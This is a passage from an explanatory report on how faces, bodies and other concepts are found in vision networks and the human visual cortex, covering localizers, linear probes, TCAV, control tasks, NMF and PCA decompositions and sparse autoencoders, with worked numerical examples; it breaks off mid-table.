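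| New pictures | faces | faces, bodies, scenes, words, objects | faces, bodies, scenes, objects |

(Baek and colleagues used a test based on ranks, so their figure for d′ is an approximation that assumes bell-shaped activations.)

So the disagreement is partly about how selective a unit has to be. A unit with a d′ of 0.4 would count as a face unit for Baek and colleagues but would fail Dipani and Ratan Murty's stricter test. All three papers agree that some units in an untrained network respond slightly more to a given localizer's faces than to its other pictures.

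The lack of correction for multiple comparisons is probably not the main problem. With 43,264 units, about 22 would pass one comparison in favour of faces at p < 0.001 by chance, and fewer would pass all five. The average of 250 suggests that the units respond to something real in the pictures. It could be a simple arrangement of light and dark that most faces in one collection share and that is less distinctive in another. Baek and colleagues found that untrained networks had more selective units for categories whose pictures produced tightly clustered activations, which fits this explanation.

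New pictures are a better test of that explanation. Baek and colleagues tried four sets of new faces, including photographs from other collections and computer-generated heads, and the units responded more to all four than to non-faces. But the paper doesn't describe new non-faces in matching styles, and a colour portrait differs from a greyscale chair in many ways besides containing a face. Prince and colleagues, and Dipani and Ratan Murty, used new pictures for the other categories too, which makes their tests harder and their negative results more convincing. A unit whose selectivity depends on the original pictures is of little use for finding faces in unfamiliar photographs.

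The effect of training on the units that are there at the start is less clear. Baek and colleagues found that ordinary ImageNet training made the fifth layer's face units less selective on average. When they added a labelled face category to the training pictures, the face units became more selective than in the untrained network, but there were fewer of them. Prince and colleagues counted selective units for four categories in a later layer and found more than twice as many after training. These results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that it is too simple to say that training produces face units.

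### How much the choice of pictures matters

Trained networks also have this problem. Dipani and Ratan Murty ran a second localizer on them, made of frames from colour videos of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and scrambled objects, with the same threshold and number of pictures per category. The two localizers picked out very different sets of units, which overlapped less than sets chosen using two halves of the same localizer.

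This is consistent with the finding that selectivity in trained networks holds on new pictures, because that finding concerns the average response of a whole group of units. The average can stay higher for faces even if many units drop below the threshold and others rise above it. A localizer can therefore give a fair idea of how a group responds but be a poor way to decide whether a particular unit belongs to it. Dipani and Ratan Murty recommend checking that any conclusion about selective units holds with more than one localizer, which takes little extra work in a network.

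A second localizer with the same few categories still leaves most object categories untested. In *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, van Dyck and Dobs (2026) measured selectivity for hundreds of object categories in brain scans of three people and in networks. Faces and bodies still stood out in the brain, as did some categories for which no selectivity had been known. But the brain and network rankings of categories by selectivity agreed only moderately. A unit that passes fLoc as a face unit could respond even more strongly to dogs or clocks, and its t value and d′ wouldn't show this because the standard set has no dog or clock category.

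## How is a direction for a concept found from labelled examples?

A localizer tests every unit separately, so it can't find information that appears only when several activations are added or subtracted. Labelled pictures can show how to combine them. Here is an invented layer in which unit 1 responds mainly to faces seen from the front and unit 2 mainly to faces in profile:

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
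|---|---|---|---|
| Face from the front | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Face in profile | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Half-turned face | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Clock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Jug | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

As in the earlier subtraction example, neither unit alone sorts all the pictures correctly, but a direction with weights of 1 and 1 does, using a threshold of 2. A computer can calculate the weights from the labels, even for a layer with thousands of units, where there are too many to guess.

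### Calculating the weights

The simplest method is the difference of means. It takes each unit's average activation for the faces and subtracts its average for the objects:

w = μ_face − μ_object = (1.5, 1.5) − (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 1).

A picture's score is w · a, short for w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …. Among all directions of the same length, w puts the average scores of the two groups furthest apart, but it doesn't account for how much the scores vary within each group.

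The difference of means can rank examples wrongly. Suppose unit 1 responds to both faces and brightness, while unit 2 responds only to brightness. A bright face gives (4, 3), a dark face (1, 0), a bright object (3, 3) and a dark object (0, 0). The mean for faces minus the mean for objects is (1, 0). This direction uses only unit 1, so it scores the bright object (3) above the dark face (1). Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 cancels the brightness and leaves 1 for both faces and 0 for both objects.

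A logistic probe can find those better weights. It turns the score into a probability that the picture shows a face,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b)),

and training chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²,

where y is 1 for a face and 0 for anything else. The sum grows steeply when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength, λ. Without it, the weights would grow forever whenever a direction separates the training pictures perfectly, because larger weights always make correct answers more confident.

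In the brightness example, the probe gives unit 2 a negative weight, although unit 2's activations are unrelated to faces. A large weight in a probe therefore does not prove that the unit responds to the concept.

For something measured on a scale, such as the angle of a finger joint, researchers often use ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors of the predicted angles plus the same kind of penalty. The usual measure of success is R², the share of the variation in the angles that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

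### Does the direction affect the network's answer?

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method that connects such a direction to the network's output. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who scanned people looking at faces, bodies and houses.) The method trains a linear classifier to separate pictures of a concept from random pictures. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, which in practice is the classifier's weights rescaled to length one, v = w/‖w‖.

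The next step is to nudge a picture's activations a tiny distance along v and see how the score for one of the network's labels, h, responds:

S = [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε, for a very small ε.

A positive S means that a little more of the concept would raise the label's score. The method is called TCAV, for testing with CAVs. The TCAV score is the share of a label's pictures for which S is positive. If a little more of "arm" would raise the "dumbbell" score for 80 out of 100 pictures of dumbbells, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score counts only the sign of S, so 0.8 doesn't mean that arms account for 80% of the decision.

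Even random groups of pictures produce some direction. The team therefore repeated the training with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discarded concepts whose TCAV scores didn't differ consistently from 0.5.

They applied the method to InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car unit, and to a successor. Using only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, they found that "arms" mattered more to the "dumbbell" label than the other concepts they tried, even though neither network had a label for arms. The classifiers' accuracy also gave a rough idea of where in the network each concept could be read. Colours were easy to read throughout, but people and objects were easier in later layers.

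To check TCAV against a known answer, the team trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with words written on them, and varied how often the word was right. They then tested each network on pictures without words to measure how much it had relied on them. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched the results. TCAV is therefore better evidence that a network uses a concept than a probe's accuracy alone, but it measures only the effect of a small change along the direction, not the effect of removing the direction entirely.

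### How far a weighted set beats the best unit

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much accuracy a researcher gives up by relying on one unit. They mainly studied AlexNet, and took both the outlined photographs and the rule for when a unit marks a pixel from Network Dissection. For each of 682 concepts, they compared the best single unit with a weighted vote of all the units in the layer. The vote assigned a pixel to the concept if

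w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … > 0,

where m is 1 if the unit marked the pixel and 0 if it didn't. They chose the best unit and trained the weights on one set of pictures, then scored both on another.

In AlexNet's fifth layer, a weighted set of units outlined 75.7% of the concepts at least as well as the best single unit. On the easier task of deciding whether a concept was anywhere in the picture, the weighted set matched or beat the best unit for 88.1% of concepts. A weighted set can copy the best unit by giving all the others a weight of zero, so the cases where it did worse mostly reflect poor training. Of the 133 concepts where it did worse on the easier task, 103 had no more than 20 training pictures.

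A concept was usually spread over several of the layer's 256 kinds of unit, but far from all of them. On average, outlining worked best with about 8 units for parts of objects, including heads and hands, and 16 for whole objects, including people. The best single unit completely missed the concept in many pictures.

The weights carry some meaning. When Fong and Vedaldi subtracted the vector for "torso" from the one for "person", the concepts nearest to the result were "foot", with a similarity of 0.12, and "hand", with 0.10. These similarities are low, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, and "grass" came next at 0.09. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the network represents a person as a combination of parts.

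Weighting raised scores five- to sixfold for networks trained without labels, compared with two- to fourfold for those trained with labels. This suggests that networks trained without labels spread concepts over more units, which matters because many of today's image networks are trained this way. A later method, from *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), computes a separate vector for each picture instead of one for the whole concept. This suits a concept like "person", since the vectors for a cyclist and a sleeping child may point in different directions.

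### Hands, heads and gaze in vision transformers

Recent probing work is mostly on vision transformers. These networks cut a picture into small patches and compute a vector for each patch in every layer, often with one extra vector for the whole picture. Meta trained two widely used examples, DINOv2 and DINOv3, without labels, by having a "student" network learn to match a "teacher" network's outputs for different crops of the same picture.

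*DINOv3* (2025) reports how well a linear probe on the frozen network's patch vectors labels the contents of a scene. On three benchmarks, the predicted regions overlapped the true ones by 55.9%, 81.1% and 86.6%, compared with 49.5%, 75.6% and 83.1% for DINOv2. These figures average over many kinds of object, so they give little information about bodies in particular.

*Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (Shkolnikov, 2026) trained linear probes to predict measured angles for hands and heads from the average of a layer's patch vectors. The probes had about 6,000 weights for the hand task.

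| What the probe predicted | Pictures | R² for DINOv2 | R² for DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far each finger bends | 8,000 | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Head pose | 15,678 | 0.532 | 0.607 |
| Gaze direction | 45,000 | about 0.58 | 0.787 |

For the fingers, layer 20 of 24 was the best of the DINOv3 layers tested. R² rose from 0.20 at layer 4 to 0.34 at layer 12 and 0.56 at layer 20, then fell to 0.53 at the last layer. Four networks trained on pictures with text did about as well as DINOv3 on this task.

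The DINOv3 probe's average error was 6.1 degrees. The angles of four of the fingers had standard deviations of 13 to 16 degrees, and the thumb's was only 5. If the angles roughly follow a bell curve, always guessing the average would give an error of about 10 degrees, so the probe removed only around 40% of the error. It barely helped for the thumb, where R² was 0.15.

The probe's design can greatly affect how well it predicts head pose. DINOv3's R² was 0.95 for nodding up and down but only 0.17 for tilting towards a shoulder. A low R² does not necessarily mean that the network has little information about tilt. When Shkolnikov replaced the plain average of DINOv2's patches with a trained weighting, its R² for tilt rose from 0.05 to 0.78. Much of the information had been in a few face patches, and averaging them with the background had obscured it. The 0.78 is probably a little high, because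 Shkolnikov also used the test pictures to decide when to stop training this probe.

The best layer also depends on the task, so a researcher looking for body pose can't assume that a layer that worked for something else will be the right one. Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026), in *PoseBench*, compared 31 networks' activations for rigid objects such as toys and machine parts, without training a probe. An object's orientation was clearest in intermediate layers for clean computer-generated pictures, but in deeper layers for real photographs.

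Other networks have achieved much finer results for bodies through further training on labelled pictures rather than probing. *Sapiens2* (Khirodkar, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on a billion pictures of people and used labels for 308 points on the body and 29 classes, mostly body parts. Its networks scored 24.3 points higher than the previous version at outlining these classes. Because of the further training, this result shows what the networks could learn to do, not what was already in their activations, which is what a probe on a frozen network measures.

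### Information the network may not use

Shkolnikov also tested networks that answer questions about pictures in words. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had information about finger angles in its activations that was missing from its written answers. A probe on the activations predicted the angles with an error of 7.3 degrees. When the network was asked for the angles and given three worked examples, its answers were off by 20 degrees, about twice the error from always guessing the average.

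A small amount of extra training on 2,000 labelled pictures reduced the text error to 7.5 degrees. Shkolnikov takes this as evidence that the network already represented the geometry and only needed to learn to express it in its written answers. That's plausible, but the angle was an average over three joints of each finger, so part of the gain may have come from the network learning which number to report. Either way, the probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how the untuned network would answer.

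### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A probe is a trained classifier, so some of its success may come from its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes with craftspeople, whose results depend on their tools and skill as well as their materials. They proposed a check for probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label, keep that label wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe on these made-up labels. Then calculate

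selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) warns that a probe could memorise that "walk" is a verb even if the network has no information about the word's role in the sentence.

A similar problem can arise with bodies. Suppose a probe is trained to tell sitting from standing using ten photographs each of 100 people, with some photographs of every person held back for testing. The control uses one coin toss per person to label all of that person's photographs. If the probe scores 95% on posture and 90% on the coin tosses, its selectivity is only 5 points. It can evidently identify people and match them to their labels, so it may have done the same for anyone who was usually sitting. Testing on new people would prevent this. Shkolnikov did so for head pose, training on 16 people and testing on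 4 others.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy on the word task, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe. For angles, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) offers a version based on errors:

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error with shuffled labels).

If shuffled labels left the finger probe no better than guessing the average, DINOv3's error reduction would be about 1 − 6.1/10, or 0.4.

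Control tasks can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74% on random word labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective method, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. Activations can identify the word, and each word has a fixed label. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe's result, but it doesn't show that the concept is absent.

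Another check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) drew cartoon scenes, each with four people and two animals, and trained linear probes to read their positions from DINOv3. The average R² was 0.88. With random weights in place of the trained ones, it was 0.33, or 0.66 once they tuned the probe's penalty. So a good part of a probe's accuracy in locating people may not depend on the network's training, because a weighted sum of enough random features can approximate nearly any smooth quantity.

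Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also predicted the activations from the positions. The positions accounted for 18% of the variation in the trained network's whole-picture vector and 2% in the untrained one's. On photographs of celebrities with labelled attributes, two trained networks again scored several times higher than their untrained versions, but reached only about a third of the maximum score. Training organises activations around positions and attributes, but a probe's direction can still be a minor part of what the layer contains.

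### Streets, suits and other stand-ins

Even a direction that is useful to the network and hard to memorise can represent the wrong concept. Suppose unit 1 responds to bodies and unit 2 to streets, and all the training pictures with bodies were taken on streets while the others were taken in kitchens. A person on a street gives (2, 3) and an empty kitchen gives (0, 0). The difference of means is (2, 3), so the person on a street scores 13, the empty kitchen scores 0, and the threshold halfway between them is 6.5. An empty street, (0, 3), then scores 9 and is wrongly classified as containing a body, while a person in a kitchen, (2, 0), scores only 4 and is missed.

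Adding those last two pictures to the training set, with the right labels, solves the problem. The averages become (2, 1.5) with bodies and (0, 1.5) without, so the difference is (2, 0), which has no street component. Negative examples that match the positive ones in everything except the concept generally keep other features out of the direction. Random negatives usually don't, because they also differ from pictures of people in setting, framing and colour.

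Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues found such a stand-in when they trained a direction on pictures of CEOs and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, which they link to the suits and ties a CEO may wear. They also describe training a direction on one concept against a closely related one, such as brown hair against black hair. For bodies, good contrasting examples would include empty clothes and shop-window dummies.

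If matched pictures are hard to get, a more specific control task can reveal the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predicted whether activations from a given step of a language model's reasoning would lead to a right answer. Activations from early steps did so more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting the step. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same step, so that the step still helped predict the label but nothing else about the activations did. At the layers they focused on, all 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. To test a probe for bodies, one would shuffle the labels separately among street pictures and among kitchen pictures. In the example above, every street picture has a body in it, so shuffling would change nothing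 and the probe's selectivity would be zero.

The most direct way to test a probe is to try it in a setting it wasn't trained on. Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes in an underwater style and a Western style, with people and animals in the same positions. A probe on averaged DINOv3 patches predicted positions with a correlation of 0.91 in the style it was trained on and 0.65 in the other. For an untrained network, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.23. In the new style, the correlation for animals was above average, at about 0.76, which puts people at roughly 0.6. Much of the direction for a person's position carried over to the new style, but the original score greatly overstated how well it would work elsewhere.

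## Do faces and bodies emerge when activations are decomposed without labels?

Training a probe requires labelled examples, so the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. In decomposition, the researcher splits a layer's activations for thousands of unlabelled photographs into components and decides what to look for afterwards. If one component is strongest for faces, faces probably account for a good part of how the activations vary across those photographs.

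### Splitting a table into parts that add up

The table, D, has a row for each photograph and a column for each unit. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates it as the product of two smaller tables:

D ≈ RW.

R records how strong each component is in each photograph, and W records how much each unit contributes to each component. Neither can contain negative numbers, so components can add up but never cancel each other out.

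Take an invented layer with three units. Unit 1 responds to faces, unit 2 to bodies, and unit 3 more weakly to both.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Headless body | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Whole person | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With two components, NMF can reproduce this table exactly. The rows of W are (2, 0, 1), a face component, and (0, 2, 1), a body component. The rows of R are (1, 0) for the face, (0, 1) for the headless body and (1, 1) for the whole person, who is therefore the sum of the two components:

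1 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 2, 1) = (2, 2, 2).

This layer has no separate component for people, although it responds to them strongly. Unit 3 belongs to both components, much like the mixed units that van Dyck and Dobs found with a localizer.

Principal component analysis (PCA), an older and more widely used method, decomposes the same table differently. It first subtracts each unit's average, which is 4/3 for all three. It then finds the direction along which the photographs vary most, and then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. The weights in these directions can be negative. Here the first direction is (1, −1, 0), or unit 1 minus unit 2, and it accounts for two-thirds of the variation. The second is (1, 1, 1), the sum of all three units.

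| Photograph | NMF, face component | NMF, body component | PCA, first component | PCA, second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Headless body | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Whole person | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

PCA's two components also reproduce the table exactly, but the first is a face-minus-body contrast. A whole person scores zero on it, and so would a bicycle that activated none of the units, so this component alone can't show whether a photograph contains a face.

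Because of the zeros in the table of activations, NMF has only one solution, apart from the order and scale of the components. Other tables have several. In the two-unit layer from the start of this report, face A gave the activations (3, 1), face B (6, 4), the bicycle (1, 3) and the house (4, 6). One exact solution uses the two units themselves as components, and neither unit separates the faces from the objects. Another uses the components (3, 1) and (1, 3). The component (3, 1) has strengths of 1 and 1.75 for the faces and 0 and 0.75 for the objects, so it separates them. Plain NMF has no criterion for choosing between the two solutions.

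The components NMF finds also depend on how the layer divides its information among units. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, tested this on simulated data by rotating the axes, which replaces each unit with a mixture of units. When they undid the rotation, PCA's components matched the originals and NMF's did not. NMF is therefore better suited to concepts that line up with groups of units, as Bau and colleagues found some do, than to a direction that depends on subtracting one unit from another.

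### The Bayesian version and its 50 runs

Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, used a Bayesian form of NMF on brain scans, with voxels in place of units. Bayesian NMF starts from the assumption that D = RW + E, where E is random error that follows a bell curve with variance σ². It also assumes that small numbers in R and W are more likely than large ones, with the probability falling exponentially. In a simplified version with one setting for each table, the most probable R and W are those that minimise

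(1/2σ²) Σ(D − RW)² + ρ ΣR + γ ΣW,

where each sum runs over all the entries. The first term penalises a poor fit. The other two penalise every number above zero, by amounts that depend on ρ and γ. This favours solutions in which each photograph contains few components and each component involves few units. (The actual algorithm draws many random samples of R, W and σ² from their probability distribution instead of calculating this minimum directly.)

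The researcher still has to choose the number of components. Distinct patterns merge if there are too few, and a single pattern may split if there are too many. Khosla and colleagues arrived at about 20 components per person using a standard criterion that balances fit against the number of parameters. Marvi and colleagues also used 20 for networks, to keep the comparison with brains consistent, and report similar results with 10 to 30. But the number comes from brain data and may not suit a network layer with thousands of units.

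The algorithm is partly random, so two runs can give different components. Both teams ran it 50 times on each person's data, which produced 1,000 components per person. They discarded any component without a close match in other runs, grouped the rest into 20 clusters, and took the median response of each cluster. This removes components that appear by chance in a single run, but a component that appears in every run may still have no simple description.

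### Faces and bodies in the brain

Khosla and colleagues applied the method to the NSD brain scans, using between 5,445 and 10,000 photographs for each of the eight people. They searched only the ventral visual pathway, which runs along the underside of the brain and is involved in recognising objects. They analysed four people first, publicly registered their hypotheses and methods, and then repeated the analysis on the other four.

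Most of the 20 components varied from person to person, but five were consistent, meaning that their responses to the same photographs had an average correlation of at least 0.5 between people. The most consistent component responded to scenes, followed by the components for faces, food, text and bodies. The photographs that most strongly activated the body component showed full bodies or body parts. The same five components were the most consistent in both groups of four people. The first group's five components also explained about half of the repeatable variation in the second group's more reliable voxels.

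To check their descriptions, the team asked online volunteers to rate how prominent faces, bodies, food and text were in each photograph. For scenes, two specialists predicted how strongly each photograph would activate scene areas. The ratings for faces and bodies correlated strongly with the responses of the matching components. Marvi and colleagues later reported the correlations as 0.80 for faces and 0.70 for bodies, using four of the same people.

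The face component had its highest weights in the FFA and other known face areas. The body component was strongest in the EBA and in parts of the FFA. Together with the food component, it was the most spread out of the five, and its location varied most between people. This fits the trouble researchers have had agreeing on the EBA's boundaries.

The algorithm received no labels for faces or bodies, so these results are good evidence that both are major patterns in the brain's responses and not just categories that scientists happened to test. To check whether the components merely reflected what the photographs show, Khosla and colleagues repeated the analysis on a smaller set for each person, with around 200 photographs in each of nine equally sized categories: faces, food, clocks, aeroplanes, elephants, giraffes, horses, trucks and motorcycles. One component responded selectively to faces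 and another to food, but none was nearly as selective for any of the other seven. Giraffes appeared often and look much alike, but this was not enough to produce a giraffe component. Bodies were not one of the nine categories, so this check supports the result for bodies only indirectly.

Decomposition was more useful for food than for faces. The food component's responses correlated with the food ratings at 0.53, compared with 0.41 for the average of the 1% of voxels that contributed most to it. The face component was no more selective than its top voxels. A localizer would have found the face voxels without decomposition, whereas the response to food seems to be mixed with other responses inside the same voxels.

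The food component also shows how uncertain a component's name can be. Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, count three papers that reported food-selective cortex in the NSD. But *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* argues that these responses reflect food as a graspable object. The names "faces" and "bodies" are better supported in the brain because localizer scans with other pictures had already found areas for both. For a component in a network, the only evidence for its name may be the photographs that activate it most.

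### The same decomposition on networks

In *Testing the Possible Origins of Category Selectivity in the Brain*, Zheng, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024) applied NMF to a network trained on Ecoset photographs without labels. The components included one each for places, faces and food. They compared each of these with the matching component from the brain study and with people's ratings of how prominent the category was.

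| Network component | Correlation with the brain component | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Faces | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Food | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A correlation of 0.5 means the ratings account for only a quarter of the variation in the network's face component. For the face component that Marvi and colleagues found in the brain, the figure is nearly two-thirds. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have processed their data differently, but the label "face component" clearly fits the network's pattern less closely than the brain's.

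Zheng and colleagues then changed the training photographs. A network trained on greyscale versions largely kept its selectivity for faces and places but lost it for food, so a face component can form without colour. A network trained on objects cut out from their backgrounds classified pictures about as well, yet it developed no robust selectivity for places, faces or food. The researchers suggest that full scenes may be crucial during training. This is surprising for faces, though not for places, which are mostly background. A network trained without backgrounds may respond erratically to ordinary photographs, in which case the face information might still be present without forming a distinct component. A probe trained to detect faces in cut-out pictures could test this.

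Marvi and colleagues decomposed the activations of six trained networks and one untrained one. The trained networks used the AlexNet, ResNet-50 or vision transformer design and had learned from ImageNet, some with labels and some without. The team ran each network on the roughly 10,000 photographs that each of four NSD participants saw, and looked for components that were consistent across the four sets.

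The untrained network's components seemed to respond to simple visual features. In the trained networks, the researchers describe patterns for "faces, scenes, words, and various animals", and report no notable differences between designs or training methods. They judged that visual similarity dominated the networks' components. (They also used the components in a new measure of how closely networks match brains, Sparse Component Alignment.)

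The networks had components for animals, whereas in the brain horses, elephants and giraffes got no components of their own. ImageNet has many photographs of animals, and its labels distinguish over a hundred breeds of dog. But the labels can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained without them gave similar components. Visual similarity would explain the animal components better, since giraffes, for example, look much alike.

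### The missing body component

Neither study names a body component in any network, but this doesn't show that networks have none. Zheng and colleagues say that their components "included" the three they name. Marvi and colleagues mention a handful of categories, and their appendix illustrates only the most consistent components, with ten photographs for each. A body component could be among the rest, or even among those illustrated, since a component illustrated by ten photographs of baseball players might represent bodies, people, uniforms or baseball.

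The brain studies give two more reasons for caution. When Marvi and colleagues decomposed the lateral pathway, on the side of the brain, they named components for group interactions, implied motion, hand actions, scenes and spaces within reach, but none for bodies, although the EBA is also on the side of the brain. *Graspable foods and tools* points out that none of the three food studies reports a component for tools, even though the photographs include scissors and other utensils. One of those studies suggests that it may have searched the wrong part of the brain, since responses to tools are often most distinctive on the side.

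Localizers have also found body units in trained networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. If these units' response to bodies really didn't stand out as a component, the reason needs explaining.

One likely reason is that there are few body units. NMF reduces the total error over the whole table, so it favors patterns shared by many units. In the AlexNet that van Dyck and Dobs tested, the largest share of face units in any layer was about six times the largest share of body units. If the two patterns were equally strong and occurred in equally many photographs, a component for the body units would remove about a sixth as much error as one for the face units. With only 20 components available, NMF might produce one for giraffes instead of one for bodies. If so, a body component should appear when more components are used. Marvi and colleagues got similar results with up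 to 30 components, which is slight evidence against this explanation, but 30 is still few for a layer with thousands of units.

Faces and bodies also tend to appear together. If the invented table at the start of this section contained only whole people, NMF would need just one component, (2, 2, 2), and the data would give no reason to split it. The test photographs can't be the whole explanation, because Marvi and colleagues used the same NSD photographs for brains and networks, and the brain responses split into separate face and body components. The training photographs might be responsible, since a network trained mostly on faces attached to bodies may have developed many units that respond to the combination.

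Bodies also vary more in appearance than faces do. A footballer, a swimmer and a man in a suit share little in outline, colour or texture. If visual similarity shapes a network's components, bodies may fall under separate components for sports fields, water and dark clothing, with no component for bodies in general.

Marvi and colleagues could narrow this down with data they already have, by correlating each of a network's 20 components with the body ratings they used for the brain and reporting the highest correlation. If every correlation were low, that would be evidence that no single component represents bodies, though several together still could. Adding pictures of headless bodies and isolated faces would show whether a component that seems to represent people is really a mixture of faces and bodies.

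### Finer patterns within the category of bodies

The number of components that represent people depends partly on how finely the researcher divides the data. In *Brain Mapping with Dense Features* (2024), a different kind of factorization split the visual cortex broadly into people, scenes and food, with both the face areas and the EBA in the people group. *Multidimensional feature tuning in category-selective areas of human visual cortex* reports finer decompositions, carried out separately within face-, body- and scene-selective areas. Each area had several interpretable dimensions, some for subcategories of its preferred category and others that cut across categories.

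Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025), in *BrainExplore*, automated the search for finer patterns and ran it on all eight people in the NSD. They decomposed each brain region separately, using four methods: PCA, ordinary (non-Bayesian) NMF, independent component analysis (ICA) and a sparse autoencoder. ICA looks for components that are statistically independent. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each response as a sum of a few entries from a much larger dictionary.

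The method produced far too many patterns for people to inspect, so one model captioned the photographs that activated each pattern most, and another proposed what they had in common. Merging duplicates left about 1,300 concepts, such as "hands" or "jumping". A third model then checked which concepts were visible in each photograph. A pattern's score for a concept was the share of its top 0.2% of photographs that showed the concept, adjusted upward for rare concepts.

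In the EBA, the search found patterns for surfing, football, tennis, frisbee, jumping, brushing teeth, hands and neckwear. Elsewhere, the paper lists patterns for open mouths, bent knees and hands holding objects. These are much more specific than a single body component, which suggests that a search of a network might find many patterns for kinds of bodies and actions without finding one for bodies in general. Several of the labels are ambiguous, though. Photographs of surfing show the sea as well as a crouching body, so we can't tell from a high score for "surfing" which of the two the pattern responds to.

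The scores are also more lenient than they sound. The adjustment can double the score of a rare concept, so a pattern could reach the threshold of 0.5 when only a quarter of its top photographs show the concept. Many of the photographs came with no brain scan at all. To supplement the roughly 10,000 measured responses per person, the researchers used a model to predict responses to another 120,000 photographs, and this greatly increased the number of concepts that matched at least one pattern:

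| Method | Concepts matched, measured responses only | Concepts matched, predicted responses added |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| PCA | 20 | 78 |
| NMF | 19 | 61 |
| ICA | 11 | 207 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 104 | 219 |

(The figures are averages over the eight people, at the 0.5 threshold.)

Part of the increase probably comes from having more photographs to choose from and less noise. But predicted responses also contain any regularities the prediction model adds, and the final score averages results for measured and predicted responses. Wasserman and colleagues checked the patterns on measured responses that they had not used to choose the descriptions, and say that confirming the new patterns will take targeted brain experiments.

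Agreement between people is some evidence that the patterns are real. For each region, the researchers compared people's lists of concepts using intersection over union, the measure of overlap from Network Dissection. In the EBA, the overlap averaged 0.84 for two people and was 0.61 for all eight, both significantly higher than for randomly chosen regions. In the FFA, the figures were 0.73 and 0.42, and only the figure for all eight people was significantly higher than for random regions. So two people's face areas shared most of their concepts, but this could be because the same concepts turn up in many regions.

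NMF did worse than single voxels in this search, even though a similar method had found the brain's broad categories. The two results are compatible because the studies had different aims. Khosla and colleagues wanted a few patterns that explain as much as possible and are consistent across people, while Wasserman and colleagues counted how many specific concepts they could match to any pattern. The sparse autoencoder did best by that measure, both with and without predicted responses. In the brain data, its dictionaries had up to four times as many entries as the region had voxels, so they had room for a pattern for bent knees as well as patterns for faces, which is harder to fit when there are only 20 places.

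## What do sparse autoencoders find about people in images?

Researchers also train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of image networks. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one with 32,000 features on a version of DINOv2 that represents each image patch as a vector of 768 numbers. A feature is one entry in the SAE's dictionary, with its own direction and activation. The result stays readable because only about eight features are active for a given patch.

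### One patch of a hand

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a patch's activations, a, into a longer list of feature activations, z, most of which should be zero:

z = max(0, W(a − b) + c).

The decoder tries to rebuild the original activations by multiplying each feature's direction, d, by its activation and adding the results:

â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b.

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions, using activations from a large number of patches. The network under study stays frozen, and nobody supplies labels. The aim is to minimise

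‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes feature activation, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. Many recent SAEs instead of this penalty use a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero. As in NMF, the feature activations can't be negative, but the directions can contain negative numbers, so a feature can represent "unit 1 minus unit 2".

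In this invented example, a layer has two units and a dictionary of three features. To keep the arithmetic short, b and c are zero and the encoder uses the directions as its weights. A patch showing fingers gives the activations (3, 4.5).

| Feature | Direction | Encoder's result for the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.4 |
| Skin | (1, 0) | 3 |
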